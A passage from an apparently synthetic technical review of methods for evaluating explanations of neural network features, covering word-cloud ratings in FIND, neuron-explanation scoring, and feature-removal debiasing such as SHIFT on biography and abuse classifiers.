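A word like "album" or "stapler" nearly identifies a product category by itself, while "good" can belong to praise or to "not good". Single-word clouds could therefore be adequate for Amazon and poor for Yelp, which would make the original suspicion correct. But a network trained on 500 reviews may do little more than count positive and negative words, in which case single words would lose almost no information.

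Having two clouds per feature explains the results less well. The rule about the opposite class makes more sense with two classes than with Amazon's four, so we'd expect more trouble on Amazon. The second cloud is there because features can take negative as well as positive values, but this is true in both tasks, so it doesn't distinguish them.

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) provide some evidence on the relevance rule in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, which also tested explanations on verb number (singular or plural). They trained a BiLSTM and a CNN on Yelp reviews, and another pair on newsgroup posts. Then they shuffled the sentences of the test documents, joined them ten at a time, and had the networks classify the mixtures. An explanation scored a hit if its most relevant word came from a document whose true class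 matched the predicted class.

On Yelp, LRP with the signal-takes-all rule scored 0.91 for the BiLSTM and 0.86 for the CNN, compared with about 0.7 and 0.66 for random words. On the newsgroups it scored 0.79 and 0.89, compared with about 0.2 for random words. If errors in relevance caused the BiLSTM result in *FIND*, we'd expect the opposite pattern, with LRP weaker on the BiLSTM than on the CNN for sentiment and stronger for topics. The comparison is rough, because Poerner and colleagues think the CNN's Yelp score is low partly because of how LRP handles two-class outputs. They also tested relevance to a class, which can be right when relevance to single features is wrong.

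The explanation in the last row of the table concerns the networks themselves. The BiLSTM ranks are so nearly equal in usefulness that an order can easily be right on one task and wrong on the other. This explanation and the one about single words seem the most plausible, but only new experiments can distinguish between them.

### A matching order with wrong descriptions

Inferring from a match that the word clouds work also has problems, because clouds that are wrong about every feature can still produce a matching order. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues made this inference when the two orders matched for the CNNs.

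Suppose a classifier has three features, each of which responds to a single word. Positive and negative reviews are equally common, and within each class the three words occur independently.

| Feature | Responds only to | Active in positive / negative reviews | Share of its active reviews that are positive | Accuracy lost on removal, after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "back" (as in "we'll be back") | 60% / 10% | 86% | 11 points |
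| 2 | "always" | 50% / 20% | 71% | 1 point |
| 3 | "Tuesday" | 15% / 15% | 50% | 0 points |

Suppose a faulty method fills each cloud with the most emotional words from the reviews where the feature is active. Feature 1 gets a cloud of "delicious" and "friendly", because most of those reviews are positive. Feature 2 gets praise with some complaints mixed in, and feature 3 gets equal amounts of both. Raters will probably call the clouds mostly positive, partially positive and neither, so the agreement scores will have the same order as the losses, even though adding "delicious" to a review wouldn't change any of the three features.

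Something similar has happened with images. Leavitt and Morcos report that Adebayo and colleagues tested methods that highlight the parts of a picture that matter to a network. Many of the methods gave almost the same highlights after the researchers replaced all the network's parameters with random ones. The highlights also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that doesn't use the network at all. The pictures still looked convincing because people find edges meaningful.

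A list of sentiment words could serve as a baseline for restaurant reviews, as an edge detector does for images. If clouds made from this list, using only the texts where a feature is high, predict the losses as well as LRP clouds do, a matching order is no evidence for LRP. There is better evidence for CNN clouds, because their words come from the windows that determine the feature's value. This isn't guaranteed for BiLSTM clouds.

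### Predicting a feature's value on new text

A more direct test is whether a description predicts what the feature does. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023) applied this test to about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron, then used the explanation to guess the neuron's value on each token of some text. The explanation's score was the correlation between the guesses and the real values.

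*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adapts the idea to whole documents, in a setting close to that of *FIND*. A feature's value on a document is its maximum over all tokens, as in the BiLSTMs. The method sorts documents into bins from low to high values, with an extra bin for documents where the feature is inactive. A language model gets only the description and 50 documents, and predicts each document's bin. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and true bins.

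For a BiLSTM feature, we could show people its two clouds and some new reviews and ask them to sort the reviews into five bins. This would show, without removing any features, whether the clouds are accurate, which premise 1 takes as given. If people sorted the reviews well and their ratings still didn't predict the losses, premise 1, 2 or 3 would have to be wrong.

People would need some instruction, because they can't tell from a word cloud containing "delicious" whether "tasty" should count too. Written descriptions have the same problem. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) found that over 30% of the GPT-4 explanations contain the phrase "related to", and it is hard to tell what an explanation like "pizza and related food items" includes.

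### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

A high correlation can also be misleading. Huang and colleagues took 300 of the neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8, a level that only about 0.6% of all neurons reached, and counted two kinds of error. An explanation can predict activity where there is none, or miss activity that occurs:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{texts that fit the explanation and activate the neuron}}{\text{texts that fit the explanation}}$$

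$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{texts that fit the explanation and activate the neuron}}{\text{texts that activate the neuron}}$$

To measure precision, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write sentences that fitted the explanation. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether they fitted. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50, even though these were the best explanations available. One neuron labelled "days of the week", for instance, did not activate on "Thursday". The original score did not predict the new one among these 300 explanations (the correlation was −0.1).

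The original scores were so high because of the choice of test texts. Each score used ten excerpts, five on which the neuron's values were highest and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake becomes visible only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is about 0.5%.

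Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, turned this into a general check on 18 ways of scoring explanations. They took neurons whose correct concept was known and altered the concept's labels. They deleted half of the labels at random to make the concept too narrow, and doubled the number of labels by adding new ones to random inputs to make it too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases. A score passed if it fell for more than 90% of neurons in every version of the tests.

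Only five metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, the overlap measure IoU, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall by itself detected the narrow concepts for 99% of neurons but the broad ones for none. Correlation detected both kinds for nearly all neurons on randomly chosen inputs, but it detected the broad concepts for only 60% of neurons when half of the inputs were the ones that activated the neuron most strongly.

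People who see only the top words in a feature's word cloud are in effect checking recall alone. Suppose "delicious" occurs in 200 reviews and raises a feature in 60 of them. The word will be prominent in the cloud, but the cloud won't show the 140 reviews where it had no effect. A prediction test on randomly chosen reviews would include those cases. It would also show which error is more common, and therefore whether the clouds need more context around each word or more words.

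Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, found a feature that makes the need for context clear. It responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". They use four measures, three of which concern what activates a feature:

- Clarity: a language model writes texts that fit the description. The measure is $|2P - 1|$, where $P$ is the chance that one of them activates the feature more than a randomly chosen natural text does.
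- Responsiveness: the same formula, but for natural texts that a language model has judged to contain the concept or not.
- Purity: whether the feature's strongest natural texts all contain the concept, measured by average precision.

The "belt" description scored well on responsiveness and purity because the texts that activate the feature most strongly contain the word. It scored badly on clarity because most sentences about belts do not activate the feature. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) draws the same distinction. Descriptions that are too broad score badly on tests that generate texts from them, while those that are too narrow score badly on tests that check whether given texts match them.

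Puri and colleagues also compared descriptions in sentences with plain lists of words, on features from a sparse autoencoder.

| Description | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own sentences, from the strongest examples | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Sentences from a public database | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Distinctive words of the 15 strong examples | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Ten words that the feature promotes most in the output | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

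The lists were worse than the best sentences but about as good as the database's. So a list of words may have some use as a description, though a language model read these lists. Puri and colleagues also note that most tests consider only what raises a feature. For a BiLSTM, half of the word clouds show what lowers a feature, so a test would have to include reviews where the feature's value is unusually low.

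### Testing causal claims

A description can predict a neuron's value even if the model never uses that neuron. Huang and colleagues tested for this by copying values between runs. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a group of neurons represents the year, replacing their values in this run with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001.

They tried this with groups of neurons whose explanations mentioned numbers, verbs, times or places. On most tasks, these groups had about as much effect as the same number of random neurons. Groups chosen by how closely their activity followed the concept had far more effect. The network therefore did contain neurons with a causal role in these concepts, but the explanations didn't identify them. No single neuron was enough to change the model's behaviour on any task.

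In a text classifier, much of this test takes no extra work, because replacing $f_i$ with its value $f_i'$ from another review changes the score of class $k$ by exactly $W_{ki}(f_i' - f_i)$. Counting how many labels change gives a second measure of how much the classifier relies on the feature, so it can check premise 3 without refitting.

The claims about words do need an experiment. If "delicious" is prominent in the cloud of words that raise a feature, we can insert it into new reviews and see whether the feature's value goes up. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use a similar test for their input descriptions, which pass if texts written to activate the feature activate it more, on average, than neutral texts do. Testing words that lower a BiLSTM feature takes more care, because a forward unit keeps its highest value whatever comes later. A word can therefore lower that value only if we insert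 it before the peak.

### Features with a known meaning

In all these tests, we infer what a feature means from its behaviour, but we can also use features whose meaning we already know. Oikarinen and colleagues did this with neurons such as those in the output layer, which each stand for one class. They checked whether a score ranks correct explanations above incorrect ones, where 1 is a perfect result. With correlation as the score, the result was 0.88 on random inputs but 0.66 when half of the inputs were the ones that activated the neuron most strongly.

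We could plant such a feature in a BiLSTM by training one of its 30 units to be high when a review complains about waiting, and low otherwise. We would then draw its word clouds with LRP as usual and also write an accurate cloud by hand. If people recognise the feature from the handwritten cloud but not from the LRP cloud, the problem is the LRP summaries. If they recognise it from neither, premise 1 is false, because even an accurate word cloud doesn't let people recognise the feature. A second planted feature that responds to "not" before a word of praise would test whether the problem is describing features with single words. To test premise 2, we could vary the planted features' output weights and see whether the agreement score follows their usefulness.

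Another check takes even less computation because it needs no new networks. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) reassigns descriptions at random among the features of a model to see whether the scores fall. With the clouds in *FIND*, the average agreement score might not fall. If we swap the clouds of two Yelp features that both support the negative class, each feature gets the other's score, and the average stays the same. The agreement score therefore tests only whether a cloud suits the class that its feature supports.

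Swapping the word clouds would still scramble the ranks, and a test of predicted values should also detect the swap, unless the network's units all track roughly the same balance of praise and complaint. In that case the features are alike, so swapped clouds would predict a feature's value as well as its own clouds do.

### An experiment that could decide

The 2020 experiment could be repeated with a few changes that separate the explanations. Four of them matter most.

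Making both kinds of word cloud for both kinds of network would help find the cause of a mismatch. For the BiLSTMs, a phrase cloud would show the run of two to four words with the highest total relevance in each review. For the CNNs, a single-word cloud would show only the most relevant word of each winning window. If single words also lead to bad predictions for CNNs, the problem is the form of the summary and not the recurrent network.

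The difference between the loss from removing features with refitting and without it shows how much the remaining features can make up for. The original network also needs refitting, so that every comparison includes the same extra training.

There are about 30 million ways to choose ten features out of thirty. Sajjad and colleagues point out that finding the most important group exactly would mean trying every combination, but a sample is enough for a baseline. For each network, we remove 1,000 random groups of ten and record the share that did less harm than rank A. If the ratings are worthless, this share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, with an average of 50%.

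Testing more networks would give more precise estimates of the average share and of the gap between removing A and removing B. With 25 networks, the average share would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points if the ratings were worthless, so an average above 62% would be fairly good evidence that they have some value. If the gap varies between networks with a standard deviation of 0.015, the standard error of its average would be 0.003, and a true gap of 0.013 would be easy to detect.

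The ratings are the most expensive part. Two kinds of cloud for 25 networks of each type make 4,500 clouds per task, or 45,000 answers if ten workers rate each cloud. Three workers per cloud would probably be enough, since averaging over many networks compensates for noisier ratings. It would also make sense to test the removal of the random groups before collecting any ratings. If removing any of these groups does nearly the same harm in the BiLSTMs, no rating could predict the losses, and there would be no reason to pay for ratings.

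The possible results on Yelp point to different explanations:

| Result for the BiLSTMs | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Phrase clouds predict the losses, single-word clouds don't | Single words leave out too much, as the 2020 paper suspected |
| Ratings predict the losses only before refitting | People recognise what the classifier relies on, but other features can replace it |
| People can predict feature values from the clouds, but their ratings don't predict the losses | The clouds are accurate, and the agreement score is a poor guide to usefulness |
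| People can predict neither values nor losses, even from phrases | The relevance scores are wrong, or the features have no short description |
| Single-word clouds predict the losses after all | The 2020 reversal was chance |

The deletion test suggested earlier for relevance scores would distinguish between the two possibilities in the fourth row. If deleting a feature's most relevant words lowers the feature's value, the scores are sound and the feature responds to too many things for a word cloud to describe.

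## Using the judgements to correct a classifier

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues use people's judgements of word clouds to repair a classifier. If most people shown a feature's word cloud don't choose the class that the output weights assign to the feature, the researchers switch the feature off and refit the output layer. They tried this on CNNs in two further experiments, one about gender bias and one about texts from a new source.

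The workers' task was simpler than in the ranking test. For each cloud, ten workers chose one of the two classes or "it could be either", and the majority decided whether the feature stayed.

### Removing gender from two classifiers

The first classifier sorted biographies into surgeons and nurses. Most of the surgeons were men and most of the nurses were women, so a network could reduce its training error by using the words "he" and "she". Such a network tends to misclassify female surgeons as nurses and male nurses as surgeons.

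If nurse is the class to detect, a false positive is a surgeon whom the classifier calls a nurse. Let FPR be the share of all surgeons who get this label, and $\mathrm{FPR}_t$ the same share among biographies that mention gender $t$, which the researchers recognised by words like "he", "husband" and "aunt". The false-positive gap is

$$|\mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FPR}_{\text{male}}| + |\mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FPR}_{\text{female}}|.$$

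When the overall rate lies between the men's rate and the women's, the false-positive gap is the difference between those two rates. A classifier that mistakes 3% of male surgeons and 28% of female surgeons for nurses has a gap of 0.25. The false-negative gap is the same measure for nurses whom the classifier calls surgeons.

The second classifier detected abusive posts. It was trained on a dataset by Waseem and Hovy, and classifiers trained on this dataset often label harmless texts about women as abusive. In both tasks, workers were instructed not to treat gendered words as a sign of either class. The table gives averages over three networks.

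| Classifier | Features removed (of 30) | False-positive gap | False-negative gap | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, original | 0 | 0.250 | 0.338 | 0.950 |
| Biographies, workers' choices | 11.33 | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.934 |
| Biographies, one annotator | 12 | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.933 |
| Abuse, original | 0 | 0.232 | 0.212 | 0.783 |
| Abuse, workers' choices | 12 | 0.303 | 0.220 | 0.770 |
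| Abuse, one annotator | 18 | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.743 |

On the biographies, the workers' choices reduced the false-positive gap by about a third and the false-negative gap by more than half. The loss of 0.016 in macro F1 is small, and some of it was probably unavoidable. The test biographies come from the same collection as the training ones, so gender is a useful cue there too, and ignoring it loses some correct answers.

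The workers kept features whose clouds contained phrases like "his surgical expertise" and "she supervises nursing students". Their answers were right because these phrases are about the two occupations, but the features could still favour male surgeons and female nurses. One annotator therefore reviewed all the clouds again and removed every feature with gendered words in its prominent phrases, whatever else the phrases contained. This stricter rule removed only slightly more features than the workers had, but both gaps shrank further, so the choice of features mattered as well as the number removed.

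On the abuse data, the workers' choices increased the false-positive gap by 0.071. By the same rough calculation as for the ranking test, that is more than three standard errors, so it probably isn't chance. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues call the result unexpected. They point out that many of the remaining features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, such as "these girls are terrible", which explains why a gap remained but not why it grew.

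One possible reason is that the workers removed features that had been reducing the bias. Suppose a harmless post mentions girls. One feature responds to insults about girls and adds 0.6 to the post's abusive score, while another responds to "girls" next to everyday words and subtracts 0.5. Workers would probably say that the second feature's word cloud could be either class. Removing that feature raises the post's total from 0.1 to 0.6, and refitting on the same biased posts may not lower it again.

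Removing 18 features under the annotator's stricter rule lowered the abuse classifier's false-positive gap from 0.232 to 0.205, a drop of only about one standard error, and lowered macro F1 by 0.040. The evidence that the workers' choices did harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that the stricter rule helped. When the researchers tested the same networks on about 19,000 Wikipedia comments, the workers' choices again increased the bias. The stricter rule reduced the false-negative gap on these comments but left the false-positive gap close to its original value.

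### Texts from a new source

The other experiment tested whether the judgements help a classifier with texts unlike those it learned from. One set of CNNs learned from 863 newsgroup posts to separate those about Christianity from those about atheism, and then classified 1,819 web pages on the same two subjects. Another set learned to classify sentiment from 3,000 reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, and then classified reviews of other things.

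| Test texts | Macro F1 before removal | Macro F1 after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts (same source as training) | 0.853 | 0.828 |
| Web pages about religion | 0.731 | 0.799 |
| Clothing reviews (same source as training) | 0.862 | 0.856 |
| Music reviews | 0.695 | 0.701 |
| Reviews of mixed products | 0.793 | 0.797 |

In the religion task, the workers' votes removed an average of 14.33 features. Many prominent words in the clouds for atheism were the names of people who posted in the newsgroup, such as Keith, Gregg and Schneider. These names help classify other posts from the same group but not web pages. Without these features, the networks relied more on words like "atheists" and "science", and the F1 for atheism on the web pages rose about 15 points from 0.567.

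The clothing classifier had no such obvious flaw, and the votes removed only six features. One responded to "my", a number and "year old", as in "my 3 year old son loves this". The phrase is common in positive reviews but isn't praise. The gains elsewhere were small. On music reviews, F1 rose from 0.640 to 0.668 for negative reviews and stayed at 0.722 for positive ones. The plain mean of the two therefore rose by 0.014, more than the reported macro F1 did.

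The religion result is better evidence for the word clouds than the ranking test, which faulty clouds could pass by showing words that happen to occur in the right class. But in the newsgroup posts, "Keith" and "atheists" both go with atheism, and nothing in the training data shows that only "atheists" will be useful elsewhere. The workers knew this from general knowledge, and they could apply it only because the clouds showed roughly what the features responded to.

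The results also make it unlikely that removing any large set of features would have had the same effect. Removing useful features should lower both scores, but here one fell by 0.025 and the other rose by 0.068. A control would still have been worthwhile, because smaller networks sometimes do better on new data by overfitting less, and the researchers don't report how well the CNNs did on the web pages after losing 14 random features.

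### Features that mix a good cue with a bad one

Zeroing a feature's weights removes the effect of everything the feature responds to. Suppose a filter adds 2.0 points for "surgical expertise" and another 0.8 if "his" comes before it. A male surgeon's biography then gets 2.8 points from the phrase, while a female surgeon's gets 2.0. Removing the feature closes this 0.8-point gap but also discards 2.0 points of sound evidence for both surgeons.

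How much removing features harms a classifier depends on what information the remaining features carry. The biography classifier performed almost as well after losing 12 features, presumably because the remaining 18 were enough to recognise the occupations. The abuse classifier lost 18 and got noticeably worse. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues list mixed features among the limits of their method and suggest combining it with techniques that train a network to keep different kinds of information in separate features.

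Both experiments used only CNNs. Redundancy could make correcting a BiLSTM harder. If gender were spread across its features as widely as sentiment apparently was in the Yelp networks, people would have to remove nearly every feature that carried it, because refitting on the biased biographies would give more weight to any that remained. A trial on the newsgroup posts would still be a useful test of BiLSTM clouds. It would not require ranking features that hardly differ in usefulness, and a clear gain on the web pages would be hard to explain if the clouds were wrong.

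### SHIFT: many narrow features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) later applied the same idea to language models in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, using a method that avoids much of the mixing. They called it SHIFT, for "Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming". Their classifier was a linear layer on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model. They judged features from sparse autoencoders instead of the model's own hidden units. The autoencoders had 64 times as many directions as the model's internal vectors have numbers, and each direction tends to respond to something narrower than a single unit does.

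They also used biographies, but made the task harder. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the labels exactly as well as profession did. The test set had equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

SHIFT first estimates how much the classifier's loss would change if each feature were set to zero, and keeps the features with a large effect. This left 67 features. A person then looked at the texts that activated each one most, and at the tokens it made more or less likely, and judged 55 irrelevant to the task. Finally, SHIFT sets these 55 to zero and, optionally, retrains the classifier on the same training set.

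*FIND* asked people about every feature first and measured importance afterwards. Measuring importance first saves a great deal of reading, since nobody has to look at features that the classifier doesn't use. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues had named the amount of reading as another limit of their approach, because BERT's final vector alone has 768 features.

The table gives percent accuracy on the balanced test set. A classifier that ignores gender should predict gender correctly about 50% of the time. The worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of gender and profession.

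| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

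With retraining, SHIFT did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, although it never used a labelled example of a female professor or a male nurse. The only competing method in the table that could work under the same conditions was concept bottleneck probing, which classifies a text by how closely it matches a list of chosen concepts.

Marks and colleagues take the tie at 88.5% as a sign that the person's judgements were highly informative, because the other selection used balanced data to find the features most responsible for gender. But any two sets of 55 features out of 67 share at least 43, so the two selections had to be similar, which makes the tie weaker evidence. The difference in the worst group, 76.0 against 62.9, is better evidence that the person chose well. Removing 55 random features from the 67 would have been a useful comparison.

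They also tried to judge neurons instead of autoencoder features, but gave up because almost none were interpretable. Even with balanced data to guide the choice, removing neurons helped much less. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the method of removal also differed, since features were set to zero and neurons to their average value. The review also gives results for a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, where SHIFT involved judging 46 features and worst-group accuracy after retraining was 92.9%, compared with 93.1% with balanced training data.

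### Deleting the words instead

A much simpler correction worked about as well on this task. The blog post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* describes deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biased training biographies and training a linear classifier on an early layer of Pythia-70M. This classifier reached 93.7% on profession and 89.2% in the worst group, almost the same as SHIFT with retraining. On the fourth layer, which SHIFT used, word deletion reached only 86.5%.

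The post also reports the effect of removing only some of the 55 features. Ten of them came from the embeddings, where the model has not yet combined any words. Removing only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy on profession and 72.3% in the worst group, compared with 84% and 58.5% when only the other 45 were removed. So much of SHIFT's effect on these biographies came from features that only detect gendered words.

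In *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, a post from March 2025, Marks accepted the criticism and explained why it matters. If an explanation lets people solve a practical problem that nobody can solve otherwise, it is unlikely to be an illusion. But this argument only holds if the explanation beats the best simple method given the same resources. Until someone finds a task where SHIFT succeeds and deleting words fails, Marks worries that SHIFT is only "fancy token deletion". A reply to the critical post mentions that SHIFT can still reveal a false cue that nobody had noticed, while word deletion requires people to know the cue in advance.

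The same comparison is missing from the 2020 experiments. After seeing "Keith" and "Schneider" in the clouds, people could have deleted the names from the newsgroup posts and trained the CNNs again. Ribeiro and colleagues had similarly asked people in 2016 to remove irrelevant words over three rounds of training a simpler classifier. Deleting words would also deal with some mixed features, because removing "his" from "his surgical expertise" leaves the useful part. People would still have needed the clouds to find the names, so success would support the descriptions but not the removal of whole features.

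### Replacing the person

Researchers soon automated the human step in SHIFT, mostly to compare autoencoders. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) first rank features by their effect on a linear classifier:

$$I_a = (\mathbf{d}_a \cdot \mathbf{P})\,(\bar{a}_{\text{pos}} - \bar{a}_{\text{neg}})$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_a$ is the feature's direction, $\mathbf{P}$ holds the classifier's weights, and the last bracket is the difference between the feature's average values on the two classes. The formula therefore includes the sizes of the weight and of this difference, both of which the two-class agreement score leaves out.

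Claude 3.5 Sonnet then rated from 0 to 4 how closely each top feature was related to gender or to a profession, given five texts and five promoted tokens. Its ratings agreed only moderately with the researchers' hand labels on 60 examples, with a kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, and the researchers had adjusted the instructions after looking at disagreements. Claude often missed real connections, so they counted any score above 0 as related.

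Karvonen and colleagues score an autoencoder by the accuracy gained from removing its features, as a fraction of the gain needed to match a classifier trained on the desired labels. Scores with and without the judge had a correlation of 0.81, so the imperfect judge made less difference than one might expect. In a separate comparison on professors and nurses, accuracy rose from 59% to 90% with a single autoencoder of a newer type at the fourth layer, compared with 88% for the original set of autoencoders throughout the model. Corrections can therefore work outside the embeddings too, although word deletion remains a strong competitor.

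*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for autoencoders, dropped the judge from this task to avoid its cost and possible biases. Instead, it picks the features that most affect a classifier trained to predict the unwanted cue itself. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same automated procedure to compare combinations of autoencoders. The procedure is convenient for a benchmark, but it requires labels for the unwanted cue, which the person in SHIFT didn't need. A good score therefore shows that an autoencoder separates gender from profession, but it doesn't show that anyone could have discovered the problem by reading its features.

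In some recent work, people still choose which features to remove. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), a sparse linear classifier ranks the autoencoder features from one layer, and the researchers pick out the gender-related ones by hand and set them to zero. They compare this method with SHIFT, concept bottleneck probing and ordinary linear probing on the same biographies.

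### Changing the weights instead of removing features

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) replaces the person completely and leaves the hidden features in place. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short test that a computer can run, such as whether the text contains "never". The method keeps a pattern if it correlates with one class in two separate parts of the data. Language models then edit texts to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning, and the pattern counts as a shortcut only if the classifier's probability for that class falls.

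The last step matters because a classifier may not rely on a pattern in the data, even a strong one. In a large collection of sentence pairs, for example, "never" is strongly associated with contradiction between the two sentences. Of ten patterns that passed the statistical tests in that collection, BERT relied on nine and its close relative RoBERTa on six. On sentiment data, the classifier relied on none of the patterns found, and correcting for them anyway didn't help.

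Ravuru and Srivastava correct a classifier by refitting its output layer on texts that contain each pattern equally often in every class. This raised accuracy by up to 12.58 percentage points on sentence pairs designed to expose reliance on shared words. On online comments labelled for toxicity, the group with the lowest accuracy reached 70.1%, the same as when people had labelled the demographic groups by hand.

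*FIND* refits on the original texts, where any remaining gender cue still helps predict the label. Refitting on balanced texts removes that advantage and can also repair a mixed feature without discarding it. In the surgeon example, if another feature responds to "his" alone, the output layer can give it a negative weight that cancels the extra 0.8 and leaves the 2.0 for "surgical expertise". But balancing the texts requires enough female surgeons and male nurses in the training data. SHIFT's training set had no female professors and no male nurses, so the classifier could not have learned from the labels that gender was the wrong cue. That knowledge had to come from the person who read the features.
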